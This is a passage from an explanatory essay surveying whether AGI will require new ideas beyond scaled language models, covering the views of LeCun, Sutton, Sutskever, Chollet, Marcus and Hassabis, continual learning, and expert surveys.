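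JEPA was supposed to benefit from ignoring irrelevant detail, but it can also leave out detail that planning needs. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) describes a simulation in which a small pusher only occasionally touches the objects around it. The encoder left out both the pusher and the objects, so planning was impossible until the researchers added a second training task, in which a network had to work out the pusher's action from consecutive encodings. Irrelevant detail can still interfere with planning as well. In *Flow-JEPA* (2026), visual noise left a standard JEPA planner with an average success rate of 67%, which a new design raised to 86%.

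Progress is still quick. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, October 2026) reported improving on earlier JEPAs from 28.6% to 89.7% on tasks with a lot of contact between objects, and from 10.9% to 46.2% on long tasks.

LeCun's company, Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI), raised $1.03 billion at a $3.5 billion valuation, Bloomberg reported in *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, says in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding* that it "starts with fundamental research" and won't have a product in three months. Michael Rabbat, a co-founder who also worked on V-JEPA 2, has since said the company is still researching and building and gave no timetable for products, according to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»* (roughly, "Billions chase 'spatial intelligence'").

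The best reply to LeCun is that predicting text can produce a world model. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. They could then read the state of the board from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity to represent a different board, the network's moves changed to suit that board.

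LeCun has also been wrong about an example he chose himself. In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no future text model would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, because nobody bothers to write it down. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year, though this doesn't prove that they understand tables as well as a child does.

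A rival approach to world models does generate images. World Labs says its September 2026 model *Atlas* produces up to a minute of high-resolution video and improves with more training compute. If so, predicting appearances may be viable even if it requires a lot of compute. But a model can render a convincing kitchen and still be useless for deciding how to pick up a cup. V-JEPA 2's comparison with Cosmos tested that kind of decision.

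### Sutton and Silver: learning from experience

Sutton objects instead that language models learn from the wrong source, namely people. He wrote *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) with David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. The paper predicts that agents will become superhuman by learning mainly from their own experience.

"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues that imitation can't take a system far beyond the people it imitates. A model trained on the best human thinking of a thousand years ago would have explained physical events in religious terms, and one from three hundred years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. To find out that Newton was wrong, it would have had to make predictions, test them in experiments and notice that the predictions failed.

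Silver and Sutton therefore want agents that act continuously over months or years instead of starting afresh in every conversation. They want rewards to come from measurable effects in the world, not from a person's opinion of an answer. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. These agents would also plan by predicting the consequences of their actions, so they too would need a world model.

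Sutton defended this view in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with Patel. He said that a language model predicts what a person would say, not what will happen. It also has no goal in the outside world, so it cannot learn from what happens there that it was wrong. Many people had cited *The Bitter Lesson* in support of language models. Sutton accepts that these models use enormous amounts of compute, but they also use enormous amounts of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, as learning programs overtook hand-built ones.

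Some AI systems have learned impressively from experience. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. AlphaProof, a mathematics system, started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated another 100 million by practising with software that checks proofs.

Both systems could check every attempt easily and perfectly, which most workers can't do. AlphaZero could play millions of games because a computer can play a game of Go very quickly, but a system learning to run a company can't run a million companies. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and Javed, his former student, reject simulation as a solution, arguing that the world is far more complex than any simulator and calling synthetic data "a big mistake". If they are right, an agent would have to learn from the slow, unrepeatable experience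 that people get, so it would have to learn from much less experience than AlphaZero did.

Sutton and Javed have founded Oak Lab to work on this, focusing on continual learning. They are aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Silver has left Google DeepMind to start Ineffable Intelligence, which reportedly raised about a billion dollars in its first funding round, according to *Era of Experience* (2026). Neither company's approach has yet been publicly compared with a frontier language model.

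Patel later published a reply to the interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argues that imitation and experience are closer than Sutton suggests. In pretraining, a model makes a prediction and gets a score, so pretraining can be seen as reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one token. He also compares human text to fossil fuels, which will run out but were still a sensible way to start an industrial civilisation. He expects language models to reach AGI first and then build successors that learn as Sutton recommends.

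This is a good reply to the claim that language models are a dead end. AlphaProof itself began with human proofs, and reasoning models combine both kinds of learning. But Patel's comparison leaves out that in pretraining a model gets a good score for predicting what somebody wrote, even if that person was mistaken. Whether a bit of reinforcement learning afterwards can fix this depends on how many important tasks have results that a laboratory can check.

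### Sutskever: better generalisation

Sutskever helped build the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, and he co-founded OpenAI, so he is not someone who underestimated scaling. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he said that researchers tried ideas from 2012 to 2020 and scaled up one recipe from 2020 to 2025. Transformer quotes him as saying that now "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers."

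He explains the age of scaling partly by business incentives. A company that spends more on a known recipe can be fairly sure of getting something for its money, while research may produce nothing. But the computers are now so big that he doubts another hundredfold increase would transform what the models can do.

He thinks the underlying problem is that models generalise far worse than people. Models do very well on difficult tests but make baffling mistakes in ordinary work. In his example, a model asked to fix a bug introduces a second one, and when the user points this out, it apologises and brings back the first.

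Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best in the world, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and he thinks current models resemble the first. Laboratories choose practice tasks with the public tests in mind, so scores rise faster than general ability.

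Sutskever is much less definite about the solution. He discusses value functions, which estimate how well things are going before the final result is known. For example, a chess player who loses a piece for nothing can learn from the mistake before the game ends. He suggests that emotions do something similar for people. But value functions are an old part of reinforcement learning, and he thinks they would mainly save time. He said he had ideas about the deeper problem that he couldn't discuss, and his company, Safe Superintelligence, had released no product at that point.

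Supporters of scaling can answer that models generalise better when their training is broader, as Amodei argues by comparing GPT-1 with GPT-2. OpenAI's research agents have also improved a good deal since Sutskever's interview. But better performance on tasks like those in training doesn't show how well a model handles unfamiliar ones, and Sutskever didn't offer a measurement that would.

### How much practice people need

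The most concrete evidence for Sutskever's view is how little data people need to learn. In Florida, a teenager must log 50 hours of supervised driving before getting a licence. Waymo's driverless taxi system has travelled more than 200 million miles on real roads and billions in simulation, according to Transformer. At 30 miles an hour, 50 hours is 1,500 miles, so Waymo's road mileage alone is over 130,000 times greater.

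That ratio exaggerates the difference. Waymo's total includes all the miles its cars have driven with passengers, and nobody claims that the cars needed all of them to learn. New drivers also have a lot of accidents, while a taxi company has to be safe from the first day. But even if Waymo's cars could have learned from a hundredth of the miles, they would still have needed more than a thousand times as many as the teenager.

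The gap for language is also large. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a 13-year-old has encountered fewer than 100 million words. Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many, and some later models have used more.

The usual reply, like Amodei's, is that evolution has already pretrained people. The teenager has also had 16 years of practice at seeing and moving. On this view, it is unfair to compare the teenager's 50 hours with everything the machine has ever learned.

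The reply is right about the comparison, but evolution can't have done what pretraining does. The human genome has about 3 billion letters of four kinds, or two bits each, so it holds at most about 750 megabytes, and it has to specify the rest of the body as well. Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, nearly 200 times as much. The genome has room for a wiring plan, some drives and reflexes, and an efficient way of learning, but not for a list of the strengths of the brain's connections.

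The sceptics say machines lack an efficient way of learning, so if evolution explains why people learn more efficiently, that may support the sceptics' case. Sutskever adds that evolution plausibly explains sight and movement, but that people also learn mathematics and programming quickly, and their ancestors did neither. This argument is strong but not decisive, because mathematics may draw on older abilities for handling space, quantity and language, and people invented its notation to suit the brains they had.

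A better reply from supporters is that pretraining, like evolution, may be an inefficient process that produces an efficient way of learning. GPT-3's ability to learn tasks from its prompt may have been an early sign of this. If so, the fair test is how quickly a trained model and an adult learn something new to both. Models do well when the new material fits in a prompt, but they look worse on skills that take practice, such as using a particular office program, which a new employee learns in a few days.

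### Chollet: intelligence as efficiency

Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher who worked at Google, thinks "intelligence" should mean efficiency at learning new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argues that a test of skill is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data.

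He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, over some range of tasks, given what it starts with. Leaving out some weights, his measure has the form

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)]

The average covers tasks on which the system reaches a required level of skill. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is what it learns from during training. Generalisation difficulty is the fraction of the solution that the system couldn't have got directly from its training. If two systems become equally good at the same new game, one after ten hours of practice and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent, unless it started with more relevant knowledge.

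Nobody can calculate this in practice, because it depends on the length of the shortest program for a task, and no general procedure can find that. Chollet therefore designed a test, now called ARC-AGI. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge, such as counting and the idea of an object.

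Chollet thinks deep learning is good at one of two kinds of abstraction, recognising that things are similar, as when it groups photographs of cats. The other kind is finding an exact procedure, such as "take the largest shape and reflect it", which works on a grid of any size. A system could find such procedures by searching through short programs, but there are far too many to try them all. With 100 possible steps to choose from, there are 10^10 programs of five steps and 10^20 of ten. He proposes letting a neural network suggest which programs to try. In 2025 he and Mike Knoop founded the company Ndea to pursue this approach.

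Others had already shown that a simple version works. In 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt got GPT-4o to write thousands of short programs for each ARC puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. This solved far more puzzles than asking the model directly for the answer.

Reasoning models now do much of this without a separate search program, since they write out possible rules, test them and try others. Chollet interpreted OpenAI's early results with such models as a kind of program search in ordinary language. If that is right, he correctly identified in 2019 what was missing. But the laboratories supplied it by training transformers with reinforcement learning, which supporters of scaling count as a success for their approach. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 is similarly ambiguous, because both sides can explain it.

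One can also accept Chollet's definition but doubt that it matters for AGI. Suppose a system learns a thousand times less efficiently than a person, but its developers can afford to train it on nearly every kind of work. It would count as AGI under OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI only by performance, but would still be rather unintelligent by Chollet's measure. LeCun would side with Chollet, since he argues in The Decoder's report *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* that intelligence appears when a system solves new problems without prior training. The practical importance of this distinction depends on how much valuable work consists of situations that nobody could have put in the training data.

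### Marcus: symbols and rules

Marcus has made his argument for longer than any of the others. In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he described a simple network that learns to copy binary numbers. If it is trained only on even numbers, which all end in 0, and then given an odd number, it copies the other digits but still ends with a 0. A person sees after a few examples that the rule is "output whatever comes in" and applies it to any number.

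According to Marcus, the person has a variable, a placeholder that can stand for anything, and a rule that applies whatever the variable's value. He thinks minds also need to represent structured relations and keep track of particular individuals. Ordinary computer programs do all of this easily, but they are bad at learning from messy data, so he recommends neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic programs.

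Some of the most admired AI systems are neurosymbolic. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry (2024) used a language model to suggest new lines and points for a geometry problem, and a symbolic program to deduce what followed. It solved 25 of 30 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a conventional search through possible moves. Language models also write and run ordinary programs to get exact answers, which Marcus regards as a belated admission that he was right.

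The Olympiad also provides the best evidence against him. In July 2024 a later version of AlphaGeometry, working with AlphaProof, reached the silver-medal standard using formal languages that software could check. A year later a version of Gemini reached the gold-medal standard entirely in natural language. Olympiad mathematics ought to suit explicit rules, yet a network that used no symbolic component when solving the problems did better than the previous year's neurosymbolic system.

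A model that runs its calculations in Python still depends on symbols, as Marcus could point out. But programming languages have existed since the 1950s. If neural networks only needed access to one, then symbolic structure was important, but laboratories could get it without a breakthrough. Marcus needs the stronger claim that symbols must be part of how the system thinks, and the evidence for that has weakened.

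### Where the five disagree

These arguments are sometimes lumped together as one expert consensus against language models. In fact their authors disagree on almost everything except that conclusion.

Sutton and Marcus disagree most directly. Marcus wants researchers to build in variables and rules, and Sutton's *Bitter Lesson* warns against building in how people believe they think. Chollet falls between them, because he wants the system to use programs but expects it to find them by search.

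LeCun and Sutton disagree about how children learn. LeCun emphasises how much a child learns by watching, and in 2016 he compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake made mostly of learning by prediction. Sutton points to the child waving its hands about and trying things. In Klindt and colleagues' work with a simulated arm, LeJEPA failed to recover the joint angles when its data came from an arm pursuing a goal. This result matters to the disagreement because an agent that learns in Sutton's way will produce a lot of such data unless it also explores for its own sake.

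Researchers who argue that new concepts are needed disagree about whether people learn from less data than machines do. Sutskever thinks people need far less, whereas LeCun calculates that a four-year-old has taken in about as much data as a language model is trained on. They also disagree about how to judge a system that needs a lot of practice. AlphaProof's 100 million practice proofs would lower its score on Chollet's measure of intelligence, but Silver and Sutton present them as a triumph.

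The disagreement is a good reason to doubt any one of the proposals, because LeCun, Sutton and Marcus are all distinguished researchers and at most one of them can be right about what matters most. It is a much weaker reason to doubt that something is missing. Someone who gave each of the five proposals only a 10% chance of being the one indispensable idea, and thought at most one could be right, should still give a 50% chance that one of them is.

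The five opinions all react to the same failures in the same models, so they are not independent evidence. If training on a wider range of tasks removes those failures, all five arguments lose much of their support.

Most of the proposals also draw on old ideas. Reinforcement learning, program search and symbolic reasoning all go back decades, and JEPA combines familiar parts in a new way. Only Sutskever may have a new concept, but he hasn't described it. So the missing breakthrough, if there is one, could be another combination of old techniques, as reasoning models were.

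No one has tested any of these alternatives at the scale of a frontier language model. A billion dollars is a lot for a company with no product, but very little compared with what the largest data-centre companies spend. V-JEPA 2's encoder has a billion parameters, fewer than the largest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and nobody could have predicted from GPT-2 how far language models would go.

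## The view that one or two more ideas are needed, and what researchers believe

Some researchers expect to build AGI on top of language models but suspect it will take one or two more ideas. The best known of them is Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and ran Google DeepMind until August 2026. He then became chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind loses both its CEO and chief scientist*.

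### Even odds on a missing idea

Hassabis is "pretty sure" that pretraining, reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning will be part of the final design of AGI, according to StationLM's *How to Build the Future* (2026), a transcript of an April interview with the start-up investor Y Combinator. He thinks it is about equally likely that incremental improvements to those techniques will be enough or that one or two big ideas are still missing. He doubts that more than two are missing.

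Hassabis gave the same odds earlier that month in an interview with the podcaster Harry Stebbings, which Versolexis transcribes. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs* that in January he had leaned further towards new ideas. He was already certain then that large pretrained models would be a key component of AGI, and he rejected LeCun's view that they are a dead end.

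In Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* (2025), Hassabis compares the missing breakthroughs to the transformer or AlphaGo. The transformer was a new network design, while AlphaGo combined existing techniques, so the missing breakthroughs could be of either kind. He told Y Combinator that his researchers were revisiting AlphaGo's methods at a larger scale.

His laboratory has pursued both possibilities. He said on Google DeepMind's own podcast in December 2025 that about half its effort went into scaling and half into innovation. He thinks that scaling also takes innovation and that testing new ideas takes a lot of compute, so the two halves overlap.

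This view also suits his company, since a laboratory known for research benefits if people believe new ideas are needed, much as one known for its data centres benefits from belief in scaling. Hassabis told Stebbings that Google and DeepMind had made about 90% of the breakthroughs behind modern AI, and that laboratories able to invent new algorithms would gain an advantage as the old ideas stopped producing progress.

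His list of unsolved problems includes continual learning, memory, long-term planning and consistency. As an example of inconsistency, he describes playing chess against Gemini, Google's language model, which sometimes evaluates a move, identifies it as a blunder, finds nothing better and plays it anyway. He thinks one or two tweaks might fix such gaps, so he doesn't expect every problem to need a breakthrough.

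### How his dates moved

Hassabis uses a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a system to have every cognitive ability that people have, including the ability to come up with something like general relativity. Kantrowitz's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025) reports that in January 2025 he thought this was three to five years away. By December he was saying five to ten years. Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reports that in May he had returned to an estimate of around 2030, and Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that in October he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine two to three years.

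In June, Marcus (2026) complained in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that two of these estimates, made only months apart, didn't match. The table lists the estimates in order.

| Date of interview or talk | Estimate | Years implied | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Three to five years | 2028–2030 | Kantrowitz |
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | 2030–2035 | Axios |
| January 2026 | Five to ten years | 2031–2036 | Kantrowitz |
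| Early April 2026 | "Very good chance" within five years | By 2031 | Versolexis |
| Late April 2026 | About 2030 | 2030 | StationLM |
| May 2026 | About 2030, possibly 2029 | 2029–2030 | Axios |
| June 2026 | 2030, plus or minus a year | 2029–2031 | Marcus |
| October 2026 | Two to three years | 2028–2029 | Tom's Guide |

In May Hassabis credited agents and a growing confidence that the industry was on the right technical path. Neither Axios nor Tom's Guide reports him saying that anyone had found a missing idea, and his list of problems has hardly changed. Long-term memory, hierarchical planning and consistency were on it in January 2025 and were still on it in April 2026.

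A researcher can expect AGI soon and still think there is an even chance that an idea is missing. Suppose the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 is 80% if existing methods are enough and 20% if they aren't. If the two cases are equally likely, the overall chance is 50%. Hassabis could therefore bring his date for AGI forward because agents are improving quickly, without changing his mind about whether something is missing.

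Marcus prefers the January 2026 estimate and thinks AGI won't arrive this decade. He is right that the estimates conflict, but he compares the later one with the longest estimate in the series. The October estimate is close to what Hassabis was saying in January 2025. When Stebbings asked Hassabis whether his expectations had changed, Hassabis said "not really", because he and Shane Legg had predicted in 2010 that AGI would take about 20 years. Hassabis also told Axios that he had used some provocative language in May to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously. The changes in his dates are therefore weak evidence about how the research is going.

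### Altman and Vinyals

Sam Altman made a similar-sounding remark in a March 2026 talk. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, quotes him as betting that there is "another new architecture to find". Altman expected it to be as big an improvement as the transformer was over LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time. He advised using AI to help look for it.

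Marcus presents this as a retreat, since Altman had claimed 14 months earlier that people now knew how to build AGI. But in the quoted passage Altman says only that a better architecture exists, not that AGI needs one. Someone could believe that transformers will reach AGI and that another design would get there more efficiently.

Oriol Vinyals, then co-leader of the Gemini programme, held a view closer to Hassabis's. In May 2026, The Decoder reported that he thought models had become strong at programming and mathematics and that their reasoning was getting more general. He would probably have called them AGI if he had seen them seven years earlier, but he thought they still couldn't learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. In August he left Google to help found Discovery Loop, a company that plans to automate machine-learning experiments.

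Koray Kavukcuoglu, who succeeded Hassabis at Google DeepMind, credits the laboratory's recent gains to progress in using AI systems to help develop their successors (Mint, *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, 2026). His explanation doesn't involve a missing idea.

### Why networks overwrite what they know

Hassabis, Vinyals and Sutton all want models that keep learning. This is hard because a neural network stores different pieces of knowledge in the same parameters.

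Suppose a tiny network has two parameters, w₁ and w₂, and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It has learned to output 2 for the inputs (1, 1), with both parameters set to 1. A programmer then trains it on a new fact, that the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. Because x₂ is zero, changing w₂ has no effect on the error, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ alone. The network now gives 4 for the old inputs instead of 2.

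The network could get both facts right with w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1, and training on the two facts together would find those values. Training on the new fact alone doesn't find them, because the error doesn't depend on the old fact, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

The obvious solution is to mix old data with the new. Laboratories do this when they train a new model from scratch, but that takes months and trillions of tokens. Replaying only a sample of the old data takes less time and data, but it protects less against forgetting.

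Another solution is to make important parameters harder to change. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, including Hassabis, proposed a way to do this in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017). During training on a new task, the program minimises

(error on the new task) + (λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ is the current value of a parameter and θᵢ* is its value after training on the old task. Fᵢ estimates how much the old task depends on that parameter, and λ sets the strength of the protection. In the example, the old fact depends equally on both parameters. The penalty pulls w₁ towards 1 while the new fact pulls it towards 3, so it settles in between and both answers are wrong. The penalty treats each parameter separately, so it resists raising w₁ even when lowering w₂ would compensate.

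Some recent proposals reduce the sharing. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues gave a language model a large table of memory slots, only a few of which it uses for any one token. To teach the model new facts, they changed only the slots that those facts used more heavily than usual. Ordinary training on the new facts lowered the model's score on a set of older trivia questions by 89%, compared with 11% when only the selected slots were changed. The model learned about as much either way.

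Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues at Google took a different approach in *Nested Learning* (2025). An ordinary language model has only two kinds of memory, the current conversation, which changes with every token, and its parameters, which are frozen after training. *Nested Learning* adds blocks of parameters that update at various speeds in between. A block that updates every few tokens can store a name that somebody has just mentioned, but will soon overwrite it. Other blocks update only after thousands of tokens, based on what those tokens have in common, so they change slowly and retain more.

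Their test model, Hope, had up to 1.3 billion parameters. It predicted text better than a transformer of similar size and did well at finding particular facts in long passages. These results are encouraging, but they don't show that a frontier model could learn a job over several months without getting worse at other things.

Even a network that never forgot would be awkward to run as a product. Millions of people use the same model, so a laboratory would have to keep what the model learned from one customer away from the others, perhaps by storing each customer's changes separately. Safety tests before release would also be less informative if the model kept changing afterwards.

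### Working from notes

For now, developers give models a long context (the text a model can use at one time) and let them keep notes in files. Hassabis agreed with his Y Combinator interviewer that this is "duct tape". He said a million tokens is plenty for most documents but holds only about 20 minutes of live video. At that rate, a month of waking hours would take about 1.4 billion tokens.

A standard transformer compares each token with every earlier one, so a context 1,400 times longer needs about two million times as many comparisons. Engineers have methods that need less computation, but the model still has to find the few relevant items among everything it has stored. Hassabis would prefer a system that keeps only what matters.

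Notes help AI agents more than one might expect. In September 2025, Anthropic reported that letting an agent save notes to files and clear old material from its context improved performance by 39% on an internal test of search tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists much larger achievements, including the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks. At ten tokens a line, the program is about 5 million tokens long, five times what fits in a million-token context.

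Large programs suit agents unusually well, though, because everything the agent needs to remember is already in files and it can run tests to find its mistakes. Hassabis said in April that agents were useful for parts of tasks but adapted poorly to the situations people put them in. He had seen people run dozens of agents for 40 hours, but had not seen results that justified the effort.

Notes are also better for facts than for skills. An agent can record that a client hates long emails, but a page of advice about negotiating won't make it a good negotiator. Notes may be enough if a model already has most of the skills a job requires and lacks only facts about the workplace, but probably not if the job takes months of practice to learn.

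### New ideas can be expensive to recognise

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, list paradigm shifts as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence, along with scaling, large groups of cooperating agents, and AI systems that improve themselves. But a new paradigm may be hard to recognise, before or after AGI, until somebody has trained a large model with it. Hassabis told Stebbings that researchers have to test an algorithm "at a reasonable scale", because otherwise its benefits may disappear in the main system.

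A good idea can also look bad at first. Suppose a new design has a loss 20% higher than a transformer's at 1 billion parameters but improves faster with size, at an exponent of 0.10 instead of the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues found. If the loss had no floor, the new design would catch up at about 2 trillion parameters. Researchers could detect the faster improvement in small models, since each doubling would lower the loss by 6.7% instead of 5.1%. They would then have to persuade someone to pay for a model 2,000 times larger based on that trend.

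Waiting for cheaper computers doesn't help much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that hardware improvements multiply compute per dollar by about 1.5 each year. At that rate, the cost of a $100 million experiment would take more than 11 years to fall to $1 million. Algorithmic efficiency improves faster, roughly tripling each year, but many of those gains come from refining existing designs and might not carry over to a different one.

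The lack of a successful rival to the transformer is therefore only modest evidence that none exists. But supporters of any bad idea can also say that it needs more compute. A small-scale trend like the one above at least gives a laboratory a reason to choose one candidate over another.

### What the surveys measured

The most frequently cited figure on this question comes from a survey for a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which published the results in March 2025. Of the 475 respondents, about two thirds were academics and about a fifth worked in corporate research. 76% said that "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025) calls this an "overwhelming consensus", which is too strong because nearly a quarter of respondents didn't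 share the view.

The question doesn't quite measure whether researchers think AGI needs new ideas, though people now cite the result to show that most do. "Scaling up" suggests making the same systems bigger, so someone could answer "unlikely" and still expect many small refinements to be enough. Someone who gives scaling a 40% chance could also answer "unlikely", and that is not far from Hassabis's position.

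Other answers suggest that many respondents thought AGI would need something new. RTInsights reports that 84% thought neural networks alone were insufficient for AGI, and more than 60% thought human-level reasoning required combining them with symbolic AI. They answered before Gemini's gold-medal result at the Mathematical Olympiad, so some may have changed their minds.

The larger problem is the word "current", because respondents answered before most of today's reasoning models and agents existed. Someone who thought in 2024 that language models needed a new way to reason might regard reinforcement learning on checkable problems as that new way, while another respondent might see no important difference between the systems of 2024 and those of 2026. The 76% figure is good evidence of what these researchers thought about the methods they knew, but we can't infer from it how many would say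 the same about the systems of 2026. A new survey should name the methods it covers and include a separate question about whether refinements would be enough.

A more recent judgement comes from AI100, a Stanford project that asks a panel of experts to assess AI every five years. *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November the panel credited scaling with the main advances of the past five years but warned of a shortage of new, high-quality data and excessive compute costs. The panel had 12 members, including its chair, Michael Wooldridge, so its report gives the considered opinion of a small group and doesn't measure what the field believes.

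Constantin also reports that the panel thinks further progress will depend on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. Laboratories already work on all three, so the panel's warning about scaling gives little support to the claim that AGI needs an undiscovered idea. The warning is compatible with steady improvement by means other than scaling.

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive are even less direct evidence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND that language models mostly drafted under human direction, finds that estimates have moved earlier across surveys, prediction markets and compute-based models. It also notes that the field has no resolved forecasts, so nobody's accuracy can be checked. The methods also aren't fully independent, because forecasters of every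 kind see the same new AI models and read the same news.

The large expert survey in their October 2025 review dates from 2023, so it has the same problem as the AAAI's. Its median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. Its median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Wording the same question differently moved the answers by ten to fifteen years.

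Sarma and colleagues say that forecasters differ mainly on a few points, one of which is whether current approaches are sufficient. Better definitions would remove some of the disagreement, but they report that people with similar training who work in the same organisations and have the same data still reach very different conclusions.

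## The claim that AGI research is maturing, and the case against it

Some AGI researchers thought 15 years ago that their field was moving past the early stage of arguing about its foundations, though experts still disagree about whether current methods are sufficient. Ben Goertzel, who co-founded the AGI conferences, reported in H+ Magazine on the fourth one, which Google hosted in Mountain View, California, in August 2011. In a passage that the Foresight Institute quotes, he wrote that more than 200 people attended, and that some of them noticed less of a "maverick feel" than at earlier conferences and more of a sense of "business as usual" or "normal science".

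Kuhn used "normal science" to mean solving problems within an accepted framework, but Goertzel seems to have meant something milder. He described a sense that AGI was obviously an important and feasible thing to work on, if a bit more cutting-edge than most AI research. A subject can gain that kind of respectability long before researchers agree on how to study it, so the mood at the conference is weak evidence of whether the field is maturing. The work people presented there, and what became of it, is more useful evidence.

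### Signs of maturity in the conference community

According to the AGI Conference's *Announcement* (2011), the conference sold out and was the largest and most diverse of the series so far. It was also fairly selective. Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks (2011) report in the preface to the proceedings that 28 of the 103 submissions became full papers and 26 became short ones. The keynote speakers included Peter Norvig, co-author of the most widely cited AI textbook, and Ed Boyden, who helped found optogenetics, a way of switching neurons on and off with light. Boyden spoke in a special session on neuroscience.

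Some researchers had also begun to build on one another's work. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner had proposed a theory of how basic needs steer thinking. The AGI Conference accepted a paper by Zhenhua Cai, Goertzel and Nil Geisweiller, who had built a version of this theory into OpenCog, Goertzel's AGI system. Joscha Bach, who had written a book based on the same theory, also presented a motivational system.

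The best example, which took longer to develop, is a shared outline now called the Common Model of Cognition. John Laird and Paul Rosenbloom, who helped create Soar, published it in 2017 with Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R. Soar and ACT-R are long-running cognitive architectures, programs meant to reproduce the overall organisation of the human mind, and they were rivals for decades. The model includes a working memory, separate long-term memories for facts and for skills, and modules for perception and movement. It also assumes that the mind selects about one action every 50 milliseconds.

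Rosenbloom and Lebiere were both authors at the 2011 conference. According to the publication database dblp (2025), they returned in 2025 with a paper, written with Laird and Andrea Stocco, that maps neuroscientists' theories of consciousness onto the Common Model. This is a small example of the process Kuhn described, in which rival schools settle on a framework and then apply it to new problems.

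The winners of the best-paper prize at the 2013 conference also combined theory with psychology. They worked on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given pattern. No program can calculate it in general, so they used models of human cognition to define versions that a computer can calculate (Kühnberger, Rudolph and Wang, 2013, *Report on the Sixth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*).

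The evidence for steady progress is weaker. In the AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release*, Goertzel said in 2010 that research was "progressing steadily year by year". But the evidence he mentioned was a study of AI researchers' opinions, which showed that more of them expected human-level AI within a few decades.

In *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, Goertzel (2026) again expected "a steady accumulation of advances" rather than a single dramatic breakthrough. This time he could point to working systems, including ChatGPT, the video generator Veo 3 and the programs that had done well at the Mathematical Olympiad. But the large laboratories built these systems, so they don't show that the conference community's own designs were advancing.

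### A field without a common goal

After the 2011 conference, Goertzel and James Barrat emailed the participants to ask when AGI would arrive. Sixty people replied, and nearly half expected it before 2030, as Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey*. But the question was about "AGI (however I define it)", so two people who chose the same date may have been predicting different things. A fixed definition would have made the answers comparable, but it would have excluded some people's projects.

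Wang explains that the projects are hard to compare because they all take human intelligence as their model but try to reproduce different aspects of it.

| Aspect to reproduce | Examples | Main difficulty, according to Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Structure of the brain | Hierarchical Temporal Memory | Some biological detail may be impossible or unnecessary to copy |
| Human behaviour | ChatGPT | Some psychological and social factors may be too |
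| Ability to solve hard problems | Watson, AlphaGo | Special-purpose solutions aren't general |
| Cognitive functions, such as memory and planning | Soar | Techniques for separate functions don't work well together |
| Principles of rationality | AIXI, NARS | One theory may not explain everything about intelligence |

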